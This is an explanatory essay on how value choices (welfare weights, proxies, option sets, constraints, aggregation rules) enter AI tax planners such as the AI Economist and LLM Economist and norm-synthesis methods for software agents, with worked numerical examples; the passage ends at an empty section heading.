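# Auditing the value choices in tools that generate policies and rules

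## What do these tools do, and where do values enter?

A rule-synthesis tool is software that produces a rule, formula or policy for people or for software agents (programs that act on their own, such as the controllers of delivery robots). Most office software only applies rules that somebody has already written. For example, a rule-synthesis tool could produce the tax brackets that a payroll program uses to calculate what each employee owes. The tool typically generates many candidate rules, predicts the results of each, scores those results and keeps the candidate with the best score.

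The score measures how well a candidate meets the objective, which is the quantity the designers set the tool to maximize or minimize. So before the search starts, someone has to decide which results count, whose welfare counts, and how much weight each gets. Welfare economists have studied these questions since at least the 1930s, and most of the vocabulary for them comes from that field.

### The main kinds of tool

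A simulated planner is a program that sets taxes in an artificial economy, where simulated workers earn money and pay tax. It adjusts the tax schedule over many rounds to raise its score. *The AI Economist* (2021) reports this experiment with two scores. One is a sum of workers' utilities that gives more weight to people on low incomes, and the other is equality multiplied by productivity. The choice of score also affected how the ordinary taxes used for comparison ranked. A schedule built on the economist Emmanuel Saez's optimal-tax formula always beat the US federal schedule on the weighted sum, but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

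Norm synthesis does a similar job for groups of software agents. A norm is a permission, an obligation or a prohibition (for example, a robot must give way to one coming from its left), and a norm system is the set of norms that governs a group. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes IRON, a method by Morales and colleagues that looks for norms the agents need to coordinate, avoids conflicts and over-regulation, and merges specific norms into general ones. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) starts from a list of candidate norms and picks a subset based on how many of the candidates it represents, what it costs, and which moral values it supports.

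A scoring formula gives each applicant, patient or household a score, and an agency or firm then serves them in order of score or approves everyone above a cutoff. Designers can tune the formula by optimisation, searching for the coefficients that do best on the objective. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) deals with a decision maker who wants both profit and welfare. Each applicant has two predicted numbers, the profit from approving that person and the change in that person's welfare.

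Language models can also write the rule. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model acts as the tax planner and revises the tax schedule after each simulated "tax year", once simulated workers with written personas have adapted to it. *TaxAgent* (2025) also puts a language model in charge of taxes, and reports that its system had the most favourable social outcome of the four compared, with more equality and little loss of productivity. Calling an outcome "most favourable" requires a judgement about how much lost output a gain in equality is worth. When an official asks a model to draft an ordinance, the objective may appear only in the wording of the request.

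### What data cannot supply

In *No Data in the Void*, the economist Kasy (2019) gave a two-part argument that no amount of data can make these judgements unnecessary.

One part comes from statistical decision theory, the study of how to use data to choose under uncertainty. A policymaker deciding whether to raise the minimum wage needs an objective, a set of policies to choose from, and assumptions about how the data relate to the world. Given these, the choice becomes "a reasonably straightforward math problem". Data on past increases help estimate the effect on employment if they credibly identify cause and effect, the new increase resembles the old ones, and the estimate is precise enough. But even a perfect estimate of jobs lost would not settle how many lost jobs a pay rise for everyone else is worth. It also would not help assess policies left off the list.

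The other part concerns the social welfare function, a formula that turns the welfare of many individuals into one number by which to rank policies. The usual form is a weighted sum:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the welfare of person 1 and w₁ is that person's welfare weight, which sets how much a gain to them counts compared with the same gain to someone else. Whoever writes the formula has to decide whom to include, how to measure each u, and what each w should be. Leaving a matter to the market doesn't avoid the choice of weights because, as Kasy points out, it implicitly weights people by their disposable income.

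His best example is the expansion of the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American wage subsidy, in the 1990s. Economists generally celebrated it because it moved money to the working poor and increased the supply of labour. But seeing more work as a good result depends on a prior view that the working poor deserve help more than the non-working poor. From the same evidence, a conventional utilitarian would have preferred an unconditional basic income.

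One might object that values are facts about people, and that a survey can collect them. That is true as far as it goes. A survey can establish what residents want. The decisions to follow the residents, to ask these residents and not others, and to average their answers in some particular way remain choices, and the survey data cannot make them. (Whether theory could derive the weights instead is a separate dispute.)

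### Two rules and one weight

Suppose a tool has to choose between two rules that affect two groups of equal size. Rule A raises the yearly income of each household in the poorer group by 2 units and in the richer group by 10. Rule B raises them by 5 and 4. Let the richer group have weight 1 and the poorer group weight w. Then:

Score of A = 2w + 10

Score of B = 5w + 4

With equal weights (w = 1), A wins 12 to 9. With w = 3, B wins 19 to 16. The scores are equal when 2w + 10 = 5w + 4, which gives w = 2 and a score of 14 for both. This is the switching value, the weight at which the preferred rule changes. People who disagree about whether w should be 3 or 5 would still both pick B, but people who disagree about whether it should be 1.5 or 2.5 would pick different rules.

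### Where the choices enter

The weight w is the most visible value choice, but values also enter through the list of people who count, the outcomes and the proxies used to measure them, the weights on outcomes, the hard constraints, the set of options, the model of behaviour, the time horizon and the final pick among the surviving rules. Changing any of these can change which rule is selected, even if w stays the same.

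Deciding who counts comes before choosing weights. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), HM Treasury's manual for appraising UK public spending, limits the scope to UK residents and leaves out visitors and potential residents, with exceptions such as overseas aid. Suppose rule A also makes seasonal workers from abroad 4 units worse off each, while B doesn't affect them, and their group is as large as the others. Counting them with weight 1 lowers A's score to 2w + 6 and the switching value to two thirds, so B now wins even at equal weights.

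Designers then choose which outcomes to measure, and often settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes a well-known failure, a risk score that health services applied to some 200 million Americans a year. Its designers trained it to predict future health costs instead of health needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so the scores led to fewer of them being recommended for medical resources. In the two-rule case, if the income survey misses half of the poorer group's gain under B because it comes from informal work, B scores 2.5w + 4 and the switching value rises from 2 to 12. Hardly anyone would defend a weight of 12, so the measurement error in effect decides the choice in favor of A.

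The Treasury manual's formula for a group's welfare weight divides the median income of the whole population by the group's median income, after adjusting for household size, and raises the result to the power 1.3. For the two rules, this makes w exceed 2 once the richer group's median income is about 1.7 times the poorer group's. With an exponent of 1, the threshold would be 2 times. The exponent is an estimate, based on international evidence, of how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. HM Treasury also requires analysts to show the unweighted figures. Real rankings are sensitive to such weights. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) recalculated the household ranking of PROGRESA, a Mexican cash-transfer programme, with equal weights on all households. The new ranking gave much higher priority to indigenous households and lower priority to poorer and larger ones.

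Outcome weights set how much one kind of result, such as health, counts compared with another, such as income. Suppose 3 of the 5 units the poorer group gains under B are health gains, and the designers value a unit of health at half a unit of income. B's score then becomes 3.5w + 4, and the switching value doubles to 4. This effect is easy to miss because the debate will probably be about rich and poor, while the weight that changed the result is in a conversion table.

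A hard constraint removes options whatever their score. If the law says that the poorer group must gain at least 3 units, option A is excluded, even for someone who weights the groups equally. Laufer and colleagues show that constraints can protect a value weakly, because they give no reason to prefer one permitted option over another. A developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will tend to build exactly the minimum. They also compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private firms can maximise profit subject to a required level of access, or a public agency can maximise access subject to a budget. Both arrangements include the same two values, but they can lead to very different service in poor neighbourhoods.

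The option set is the list of rules that the tool may consider. A rule C that gives the poorer group 4 and the richer group 7 would score 4w + 7, beating both A and B whenever w lies between 1.5 and 3. But if C isn't on the list, no choice of weights will select it. Kasy calls the choice of this set agenda setting and gives an example from development economics, where the turn to randomised field experiments has favoured policies that suit them, such as bed nets and deworming pills, over industrial or trade policy. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) examines the boundaries of the problem itself. For poverty targeting in Ethiopia, it calculates how welfare varies with the share of households the data cover, the share eligible and the size of the transfer. Planners often fix all three before any optimisation begins.

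The gains are predictions that depend on a model of behaviour. Tax models need an elasticity, a number for how strongly people change their earnings when the tax rate changes. If the assumed elasticity means that richer households will work much less under B, so that their gain shrinks from 4 to 1, the switching value rises to 3. Choosing the elasticity is mostly a factual matter. Values enter when the evidence is thin and designers must choose between planning for the average case and planning for the worst one, and also when designers decide which effects to leave out. Laufer and colleagues cite predictive policing software that treated each recommendation as a one-off, although sending police to a district produces crime records that lead the software to send them there again.

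The time horizon works like a weight on later people and later years. The February 2026 text of the Treasury manual sets a standard period of 60 years for infrastructure and 10 for regulations, so a benefit that a regulation brings in year 15 falls outside it. Within the period, analysts discount future amounts, shrinking them by a fixed percentage a year. The University of York (2026) reported in November that the government had lowered the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. At a constant 3.5%, £1,000 of benefit 30 years away is worth £356 today, and at 3% it is worth £412. The February text also discounted effects on life and health at only 1.5%, which makes £1,000 of health benefit 30 years away worth £640, so discount rates can also give one kind of outcome more weight than another.

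More than one rule usually remains after all this. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that designers cannot improve on one objective without loss on another. Rules A, B and C are all on it, but a rule that gave 3 and 6 would not be, because C is better for both groups. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* notes that with two objectives there is no longer a unique best policy, and for a broad range of policies each point on the frontier maximises some weighted combination of the two. An official who picks a reasonable compromise from a chart has therefore chosen a weight, perhaps without knowing its value.

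Researchers can also work backwards from a policy to the weights that would justify it. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) did this for a state's pandemic restrictions. It simulated health and economic results under the actual restrictions, the loosest possible and the strictest possible, drew a frontier through the results, and solved for the weight on health that would have made the actual policy the best choice. The method assumes that the state's policy was on the frontier, so it treats mistakes as preferences. The paper recommends that future users specify their priorities first instead of inferring them afterwards.

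### Audit, accountability and challenge

An audit examines a tool or rule against a stated standard. A value audit identifies which welfare weights and outcome weights a rule is consistent with. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) describes one such method and suggests that governments could apply it to a policy before adopting it, and that civil society groups could apply it without the government's permission. In the two-rule case, if a government picks B over A, its choice is consistent with any w of 2 or more. If C was also an option, w must be at least 3. The auditor therefore learns only a range for w, and must know which options were available to determine that range.

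Laufer and colleagues give two reasons for caution about what the formula alone can show. First, any decision is the optimal solution to some problem, given a narrow enough set of options and a suitable objective, so calling a decision "optimal" does not justify it. Second, an equation that omits working conditions looks the same whether the designers forgot them or left them out on purpose. To find out which, an auditor needs documents and people to question.

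An actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, that can pass judgement and impose consequences. Publishing an audit does not make an actor accountable, though it can give the forum something to ask about.

Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision or a rule and have it changed. A case-level challenge concerns how a rule was applied to one person. For example, a household might show that the agency put it in the wrong group because of an old income record. A rule-level challenge concerns the rule itself, including its objective and weights. Someone might argue that w should be 3 instead of 1.5, that the seasonal workers should count, or that C should have been on the list. Rights to bring these two kinds of challenge can differ greatly. An agency could correct every income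 record and still use a weight that most affected households would reject.

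## Who picks the objective when a simulated planner designs taxes?

In the published experiments with simulated tax planners, the researchers who build the simulation also pick the objective, usually from a few standard formulas. Their papers explain at length how the planner learns, but hardly explain why it should pursue that objective. The best-known planner is the AI Economist. A team from Harvard and Salesforce Research published three versions of the work between 2020 and 2022. Later projects have reused its simulated world, its objectives or both.

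### How the AI Economist works

The main experiment takes place in Gather-Trade-Build, a grid world where simulated workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Workers differ in building skill, so one might earn 10 coins for a house and another 30. Less skilled workers learn to gather materials and sell them to more skilled workers, who learn to build. The 2022 version of *The AI Economist* reports runs with 4 and with 10 workers, each lasting ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers.

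The workers and the planner both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. A worker's reward is the change in its own utility, and the planner's is the change in social welfare. Training them together is hard because every change in taxes changes which actions earn a worker the most reward. So the researchers first train the workers without taxes, then expose them to almost random tax rates, and only then let the planner optimise.

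Each worker's utility is:

u = (C^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

Here C is the worker's stock of coins after tax, L is the total labour the worker has done, and η controls how quickly an extra coin loses value as the stock grows. The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* sets η at 0.23. A worker with 100 coins and 20 units of labour then has a utility of about 23.7.

This formula already contains value choices. It gives all workers the same taste for money and the same dislike of labour, which leaves out workers who are ill or have children to look after. The researchers also decided how tiring each activity is. Building a house takes 2.1 units of labour, and making a trade takes 0.05.

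### The two objectives

In the first objective, the weighted sum of utilities, each worker's weight is proportional to 1 divided by income. The second is:

W = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything.

Multiplying equality by productivity looks like a neutral compromise, but it implies an exact set of welfare weights. The Gini index is built from the gaps between every pair of workers, divided by the total. When one multiplies by the total again, it cancels out and leaves:

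W = total coins − (sum of the gaps between all pairs) / (N − 1)

N is the number of workers. Suppose there are four and the richest gets one more coin. The total rises by 1, but three gaps widen by 1 each, which subtracts 3/3 = 1, so the score doesn't change. A coin for the poorest worker raises the total by 1 and narrows three gaps, so the score rises by 2. The coins the richest worker keeps add nothing to the score, but the planner can still raise it when that worker earns more, by taxing the earnings and sharing them out.

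The table compares the two objectives for four workers. The last column uses η = 0.23, treats the weights as fixed, and scales the values so that a coin to the richest worker is worth 1.

| Coins held | Value of one more coin under equality × productivity | Relative value of one more coin under inverse-income weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 17 |
| 100 | 1.33 | 7.2 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 0 | 1 |

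The richest worker has ten times as many coins as the poorest, so the weights account for a factor of 10 out of the 17. The remaining factor of about 1.7 comes from the utility formula, in which an extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many. Under equality times productivity, only a worker's rank matters, so the middle column would be the same even if the richest worker had 5,000 coins.

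The objectives also treat effort differently. Labour lowers utility, which the first objective counts, but it doesn't appear in the second, equality times productivity. Suppose every worker has 100 coins after 20 units of labour, and a new tax schedule leads them all to earn 110 coins with 40 units. Equality times productivity rises by 10%. Each worker's utility falls from 23.7 to about 7.2, so the first objective falls by more than two thirds.

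### The same taxes in a different order

In a world called Open-Quadrant, where passages connect four areas with different resources, the AI Economist's taxes beat the Saez formula on both objectives. With four workers, the gains were more than 8% on weighted utility and more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, they were 2% and 8.6%. The comparison was fairly generous to the Saez formula, because the researchers searched for the elasticity of income that made it perform best, around 3, instead of relying on the standard regression estimate of about 0.87.

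The 8% is hard to interpret because utility has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every worker's utility wouldn't change anyone's behavior or the ranking of the tax schedules, but it would turn a rise from 10 to 10.8 (8%) into a rise from 20 to 20.8 (4%). The 12% is easier to interpret because the second objective is measured in coins.

The reversal already mentioned between the Saez and US federal schedules, which was most common with ten workers, is more important for an auditor. An official using this simulation to choose between them could get opposite answers by changing only the objective. The planner came first under both objectives, but the researchers had trained it separately for each. With ten workers, it learned noticeably different taxes for the two objectives, and rates were lower overall under equality times productivity.

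The choice of objective also affects how a tax policy tested on people compares with its rivals. The first version of *The AI Economist*, from 2020, trained the planner on equality times productivity, then tried a learned tax policy on paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The policy did about as well as Saez's on that objective and better on inverse-income-weighted welfare.

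### The reasons given for the weights

The 2020 version lists three "illustrative choices" of weights: equal weights, all the weight on the poorest worker (called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls), and inverse-income weights. It then uses equality times productivity as its main objective, and notes that many other choices are possible and that the method works with any social welfare function.

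The 2021 version describes the weights in the Saez comparison as encoding "a welfare focus on low-income agents". This describes the weights' effect but doesn't justify their size. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of income would also favour people on low incomes, but someone with a tenth of another person's income would then count about three times as much instead of ten times. Economists have arguments for particular weights, but the paper doesn't use them to defend its choice.

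The meaning of "utilitarian" also changed, from equal weights in 2020 to the inverse-income sum in the later versions. A reader who sees in the abstract that the planner improves "utilitarian social welfare" could easily assume that everyone counts the same.

It is also unclear which income the weights use. The main text of the 2022 version describes them as inverse pre-tax income, but the formula in its methods section divides by C, the stock of coins after tax. The two can differ a lot. If two workers earn 20 and 200 coins and pay a flat 40% tax that is returned to them in equal shares, they end up with 56 and 164. The poorer worker then counts ten times as much as the richer one if the weights use pre-tax income, and about three times as much if they use coins after tax.

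The researchers' choice of score can be defended, but the defense doesn't help a government decide whether to adopt that score. A paper about a method needs some objective to show that the method works, and using the same score as earlier papers makes methods easier to compare. The researchers also state openly that the designer is free to choose another objective, and they list simulations that incorporate "different societal values" as future work.

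### Workers with opinions about tax

*LLM Economist* uses language models for both the planner and the workers. The main experiments have 100 workers, with skills drawn to match US census data and personas such as a teacher, a retail clerk or the founder of a small tech company. The planner can reason in words, but it doesn't choose its objective, because its instructions are to maximise a social welfare score.

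The score is the sum of the workers' utilities, each weighted by 1/z, where z is the worker's pre-tax income. If a worker on $20,000 and one on $200,000 have the same utility, the first therefore adds ten times as much to the score. The paper gives reasons for measuring utility instead of income, mainly that optimal-tax theory has done so since the economist James Mirrlees's work in the 1970s. About the weight, it says only that 1/z "encodes distributional weights".

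Because z is current income, the weight changes when people work more or less, so a worker's contribution to the score can rise when the worker becomes worse off. Suppose a new tax leads the poorer worker to earn $10,000 instead of $20,000, and the worker's utility falls from 50 to 40. The contribution rises from 0.0025 to 0.004. Fixing each person's weight in advance would avoid this problem, which probably had little effect in the run that the paper describes because pre-tax incomes stayed stable. The formula also divides by zero for someone who earns nothing, so a real tax authority would need a separate rule for the unemployed.

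In one of the two main settings, workers also lose a fixed amount of utility if they are dissatisfied with their taxes, which a language model judges from the persona. In one example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 is satisfied because he or she keeps 68% of the next dollar, against a target of 65%. The researchers decided that dislike of a tax should count as a reason against it, but left the size of the penalty to language models, which set it so that rates one bracket out of line would halve a worker's utility. The penalty is a large value choice, because a worker who resents taxes loses welfare through both the money and the resentment.

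In that setting, the language model's schedule scored 93% higher than the US federal schedule, and a Saez schedule scored 114% higher. The researchers found the Saez schedule by searching around the language model's solution, so it wasn't an independent comparison. The paper's abstract describes the results as an improvement on Saez solutions, but the Saez schedule scored higher in both detailed comparisons. The 93% gap is also little evidence of how bad US taxes are. Congress never set out to maximise this score, and a tool that searches for high scores will usually beat a rule written for other purposes.

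The researchers also tried a version in which the workers voted at the end of each tax year on who should set the taxes. With three workers, two of them kept electing each other and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the leadership changed almost every year, and social welfare jumped when a good tax schedule appeared and drifted when a poor one won. Voting gave workers a say over the planner and its tax rates, but not over the 1/z formula that still determined whether a result counted as good.

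### Leaving the goal to the model

*TaxAgent* seems to go further, because its prompt tells the language model to build the society it considers best and gives it "total freedom" over the rates. The paper presents this as a way to avoid "contentious welfare calculations". But the prompt also gives the model past figures for productivity and equality, and the researchers still make a contentious calculation when they rank the results by equality times productivity. If the model had judged a society with more leisure to be best, it could have followed the prompt and still ranked low.

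The simulation covers 50 households over 120 months, and its free market, which has no taxes, had the lowest productivity of the four systems. In the AI Economist, the free market always had the highest. The two projects used the same kind of score but got opposite results because their simulated economies work differently. Agreeing on an objective therefore wouldn't be enough to settle which taxes are best.

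In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) had language models set taxes and incentives in three games, including one where seven players can ruin an orchard by picking too many apples. The planner's payoff in this kind of setup is usually the sum of all the players' rewards. A sum counts every apple equally no matter who picks it, so the total is the same whether seven players have six apples each or one player has all 42.

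The paper's main result was that one of its language models settled on a policy in the orchard game after about 36,000 time steps, compared with 984,000 for the AI Economist's method, with a similar payoff. The researchers also found that the AI Economist's planner did just as well in Gather-Trade-Build when they removed all its information about the economy, which suggests that fixed tax rates were enough there. Gasztowtt and colleagues call their own definition of welfare "naive" and think a real one should probably have several parts. Faster search doesn't help define welfare, and it could make the problem more pressing, because a planner that learns quickly also brings about the consequences of a badly chosen objective quickly.

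### Successors and real use

*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a newer kind of planner in the AI Economist's simulated world and, like the original experiment, measures social welfare as the product of equality and productivity. One of the rival methods aimed to increase equality, but productivity fell sharply, so it scored lower. Someone who gave equality more weight than this measure does might have preferred that method.

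*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's welfare ranking depends on the simulated behaviour as well as the objective, because workers can respond to taxes only through the actions the simulation allows. For example, high earners in the Gather-Trade-Build simulation learned to shift income between years to pay less tax, but they could not hide income from the planner, which real taxpayers sometimes do.

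These planners are still research tools. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe the field as "largely at a proof-of-concept stage" in *Deep mechanism design*, a review co-written with David Parkes of the AI Economist team. They point out that the original AI Economist study arrived at tax rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. These rates didn't necessarily leave the poor worse off, because the workers got equal shares of the revenue back, but the planner's objective didn't include political acceptability. Tacchetti and colleagues also discuss an experiment that trained a planner to win the players' votes, but the researchers still had to choose whom to ask and how to combine the votes.

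The teams behind the planners are cautious too. The 2022 version of *The AI Economist* warns that its conclusions are not meant for the real world, since the simulation leaves out many of the choices and costs that people face, and that nobody can give an intuitive explanation of the learned tax schedules. *LLM Economist* notes that its workers' skills never change and that its main runs have only 100 workers. It also acknowledges that someone could misuse the tool to design policies that favour selected groups. The Salesforce team similarly warned that someone could use a future system to increase inequality and hide this behind an AI's results. They recommend that any real policy built on such a simulation use code that outsiders can inspect. With the code, an auditor could at least check whether the weights use income before or after tax.

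## How are rules for software agents built from ranked values?

Norms for a group of software agents can emerge as agents copy behaviour that works, or they can come from outside. In norm synthesis they usually come from a program that compares candidate norms and searches for the best consistent set. The earliest work only had to keep teams of robots out of each other's way. Later methods are also meant to serve moral values such as safety or equality, so someone has to rank the values and specify which norms serve them.

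Rules can depend on value choices even when nobody mentions values. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) simulated cars at a junction. A car scores 0 if it collides, 0.7 if it stops safely and 1 if it drives on safely, and norms that lead to high scores spread to more cars. Where one of two cars had to stop, the cars settled on giving way to the right in 49% of cases and to the left in 51%. Which side they choose matters little, but the scores matter more when a car has to decide whether to keep a safe distance from the car in front. Driving on with a collision risk of p scores 1 − p on average, and stopping scores 0.7, so driving on scores higher whenever the risk is below 30%. If stopping scored 0.9, the limit would be 10%. The researchers tried rewards for stopping from 0 to 1 and describe the differences as degrees of "collision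 aversion" among the cars, but it is the designer who sets this aversion by choosing the reward.

### Picking norms from a list

*Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, by Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, deals with a regulator who must choose from a list of proposals. Such lists can be long, and Madrid's participation portal hosted more than 2,000 local proposals at the time.

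The method records three relations between norms. One norm generalises another if it covers everything the other does, as a duty on all passengers covers a duty on visitors. Two norms are exclusive if they can't both apply, and substitutable if they do the same job. A norm system is sound if it contains no exclusive pair and no redundant norms. The search is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a solver maximises a weighted sum within fixed limits. Here each norm is either in or out, and the score of a non-empty system is:

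Score = w_r × R/R_max + w_c × (1 − C/b) + w_v × V/V_max

R is the system's representation of the candidate norms, C is its cost, b is the budget and V is its value support, or how strongly its norms support the ranked values. R_max and V_max bring the quantities to a common scale. The weights w_r, w_c and w_v add up to 1. The ranking affects only V, so a regulator could consult the public carefully about the ranking and then make it almost irrelevant by setting w_v to 0.05.

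Representation and cost can decide the result just as moral values can, though they look more technical. On one of the paper's measures, a norm's representation is 1 plus the total representation of the norms directly below it, so a general norm gains a point whenever someone proposes another special case of it. A campaign could exploit this by filing ten narrow versions of the same idea. Costs can include "social implications" as well as money. In one variation of the paper's border-control example, the cost of free passage rises from 0 to 6 because unchecked borders might cause trouble with neighbouring countries. The budget is 5, so the program can't select free passage, however highly anyone ranks free movement.

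### The border-control example

The example has five candidate norms for an international airport:

| Norm | Content | Value supported |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | All passengers may cross the border | Free movement |
| n2 | All passengers must register their passport | Safety |
| n3 | All passengers must fill in a form | Safety |
| n4 | Locals must fill in a form | Safety |
| n5 | Visitors must fill in a form | Safety |

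Norm n1 is mutually exclusive with both n2 and n3. Norms n2 and n3 are substitutes, because either one lets the airport monitor who crosses. Norm n3 generalises n4 and n5. The program also bars n4 and n5 from appearing in the same system, because together they amount to n3. The four largest sound norm systems have two norms each.

To turn the ranking into numbers, the method gives the lowest value 1 point and every higher value 1 point more than all the values below it combined. With two values, the first gets 2 points and the second gets 1. A norm system's value support is the total over its norms:

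| Norm system | Free movement ranked first | Safety ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| n1, n4 | 3 | 3 |
| n1, n5 | 3 | 3 |
| n2, n4 | 2 | 4 |
| n2, n5 | 2 | 4 |

If value support is the only criterion, ranking free movement first selects free passage, and ranking safety first selects passport registration. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues solve only the first case, but the second follows from the same formulas.

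The winning systems in the first case don't make sense, though. Norm n1 lets all passengers cross "without any additional action", yet n4 makes locals fill in a form. The paper makes n1 exclusive with n2 and n3 because an airport can't both require an action from passengers and let them cross without one. The same reasoning applies to n1 with n4 and n1 with n5, but the encoding omits those two pairs, so the solver treats them as compatible. An auditor who looked only at the ranking and the weights would miss this omission.

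The missing pairs also affect the result. With them added, n1 has to be chosen alone and scores 2 when free movement ranks first, but n2 with n4 and n2 with n5 also score 2. The regulator has said that free movement matters more, yet the program can no longer choose between free passage and two security duties, because two norms that serve the lower value add up to as much as one that serves the higher.

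The points are a further problem because a ranking only puts the values in order, while the method treats each value as worth twice as much as the next. Suppose the regulator places a third value, privacy, between free movement and safety, and no norm on the list supports it. Free movement now gets 4 points and safety still gets 1, so free passage wins 4 to 2 instead of tying, even though privacy has nothing to do with any of the candidates.

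Existing rules can exclude a new norm before the ranked values are considered. The paper also considers an airport that already has a passport-control duty, which is incompatible with n1, the free-passage norm. If the regulator insists on keeping the existing norms in force, it cannot adopt n1.

### Tuning norms by simulation

In the border example, somebody simply declared that registering passports supports safety. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* notes that researchers often use functions linking norms to values but usually neglect to formalise them. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) tested such links instead of assuming them. They built on the formal model in *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), which treats a value as a preference between states of the world. A norm system is aligned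 with a value to the extent that it leads to states that score well on that value.

Their example is a society of 200 agents who start with random amounts of wealth. Ten of them always try to evade tax. Agents fall into five equal groups by wealth. Four norms set the tax rate for each group, each group's share of the common fund, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, searches for the numbers that give the highest average score after ten rounds.

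The designers define two values. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index. Fairness is twice the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group, minus 1. Both can run from −1 to 1. Montes and Sierra tuned the norms to each value separately, to the product of the two scores, and to whichever score was lower:

| Norms tuned to | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
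| The product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the sample run that the paper plots for the equality norms, most evaders end up as the richest agents. The fairness norms reverse this in an unexpected way. Each round, they take 72% of the wealth of the second-richest group, because undetected evaders tend to rise into the upper groups, and pay 42% of the fund to the middle group. Their fines are not especially high. These transfers also impoverish many honest agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the wealth range. Many people would call this unfair, but the formula for fairness covers only evaders, so the optimiser did not account for the effect on anyone else.

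Montes and Sierra explicitly leave the meaning of each value, including its scale, to the system designer. In their example, a score of 0.74 on both values corresponds to a Gini index of 0.13 for one and 87% of evaders being in the poorest group for the other. These results count as equally good only because the designers scaled both measures to the same range.

The paper also provides two checks that an auditor could use. The first scores norms tuned for one value on the other values, as in the table. The second uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit. It switches the norms on one at a time from a baseline where nothing changes, and averages each norm's contribution over every possible order. For the equality norms, tax collection gets a credit of 0.50, while redistribution, detection and fines get between 0.01 and 0.07. An official who defended those fines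 as a way to promote equality would have little support from the simulation. Tax collection gets 0.00 in the system tuned to the product, but this may be because gains and losses cancelled out, since adding a norm in that system can lower the score as well as raise it.

### Whose ranking?

So far the ranking has come from the designer or from "society". Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues assume that a society has one strict order of values, with no ties. Real groups disagree, and *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) addresses this by tuning norms to the values of several groups of agents at once. Another approach is to merge everyone's values first. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) take a simple average of the agents' preferences, though they warn that the choice between utilitarian and egalitarian merging can "profoundly influence" the outcome. They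 had not tested their method on real data.

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, turned this choice into a single number, p. Their method, ℓp-regression, looks for the value system closest to everyone's own. For a single weight s, where person i would choose sᵢ, it minimises:

|s − s₁|ᵖ + |s − s₂|ᵖ + … + |s − sₙ|ᵖ

A higher p makes large distances count for more. Suppose five people are deciding about the airport. Three give safety a weight of 0.2, one gives it 0.3 and one gives it 0.9, and each gives the remaining weight to free movement.

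| p | Merged weight on safety | Largest distance from anyone's own weight | Value ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 0.20 | 0.70 | Free movement |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.54 | Free movement |
| ∞ (egalitarian) | 0.55 | 0.35 | Safety |

When the exponent p is 1, the majority gets what it asked for. As p grows towards infinity, the method gives weight only to the person furthest from the result. In the border example, the first-ranked value and the winning norm system both change when p is just above 5. This happens even though the five people's opinions stay the same, and most of them would never hear about the exponent.

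Neither extreme of p is obviously right. At p = 1, the result is the same as if the fifth person had not taken part. At infinity, that person has a lot of power and a reason to exaggerate, because claiming a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.9 would move the result from 0.55 to 0.60. The labels can also mislead. The "worst-off" person here is the one whose stated values are furthest from the consensus, who may well be rich, so protecting that person is different from giving a high welfare weight to the poor.

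The effect also appears in real data. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, merged values from a Dutch consultation on energy and from the European Values Study, and obtained different consensus systems depending on the principle. Other methods have a similar dial. In *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025), a parameter of 1 weights everyone's utility equally, and as it approaches 0 the weight moves to whoever is worst off. The facilitator chooses the merging rule in advance. (Whether participants could choose it themselves belongs with the later discussion of voting and elicitation.)

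### Learning values and reaching agreements

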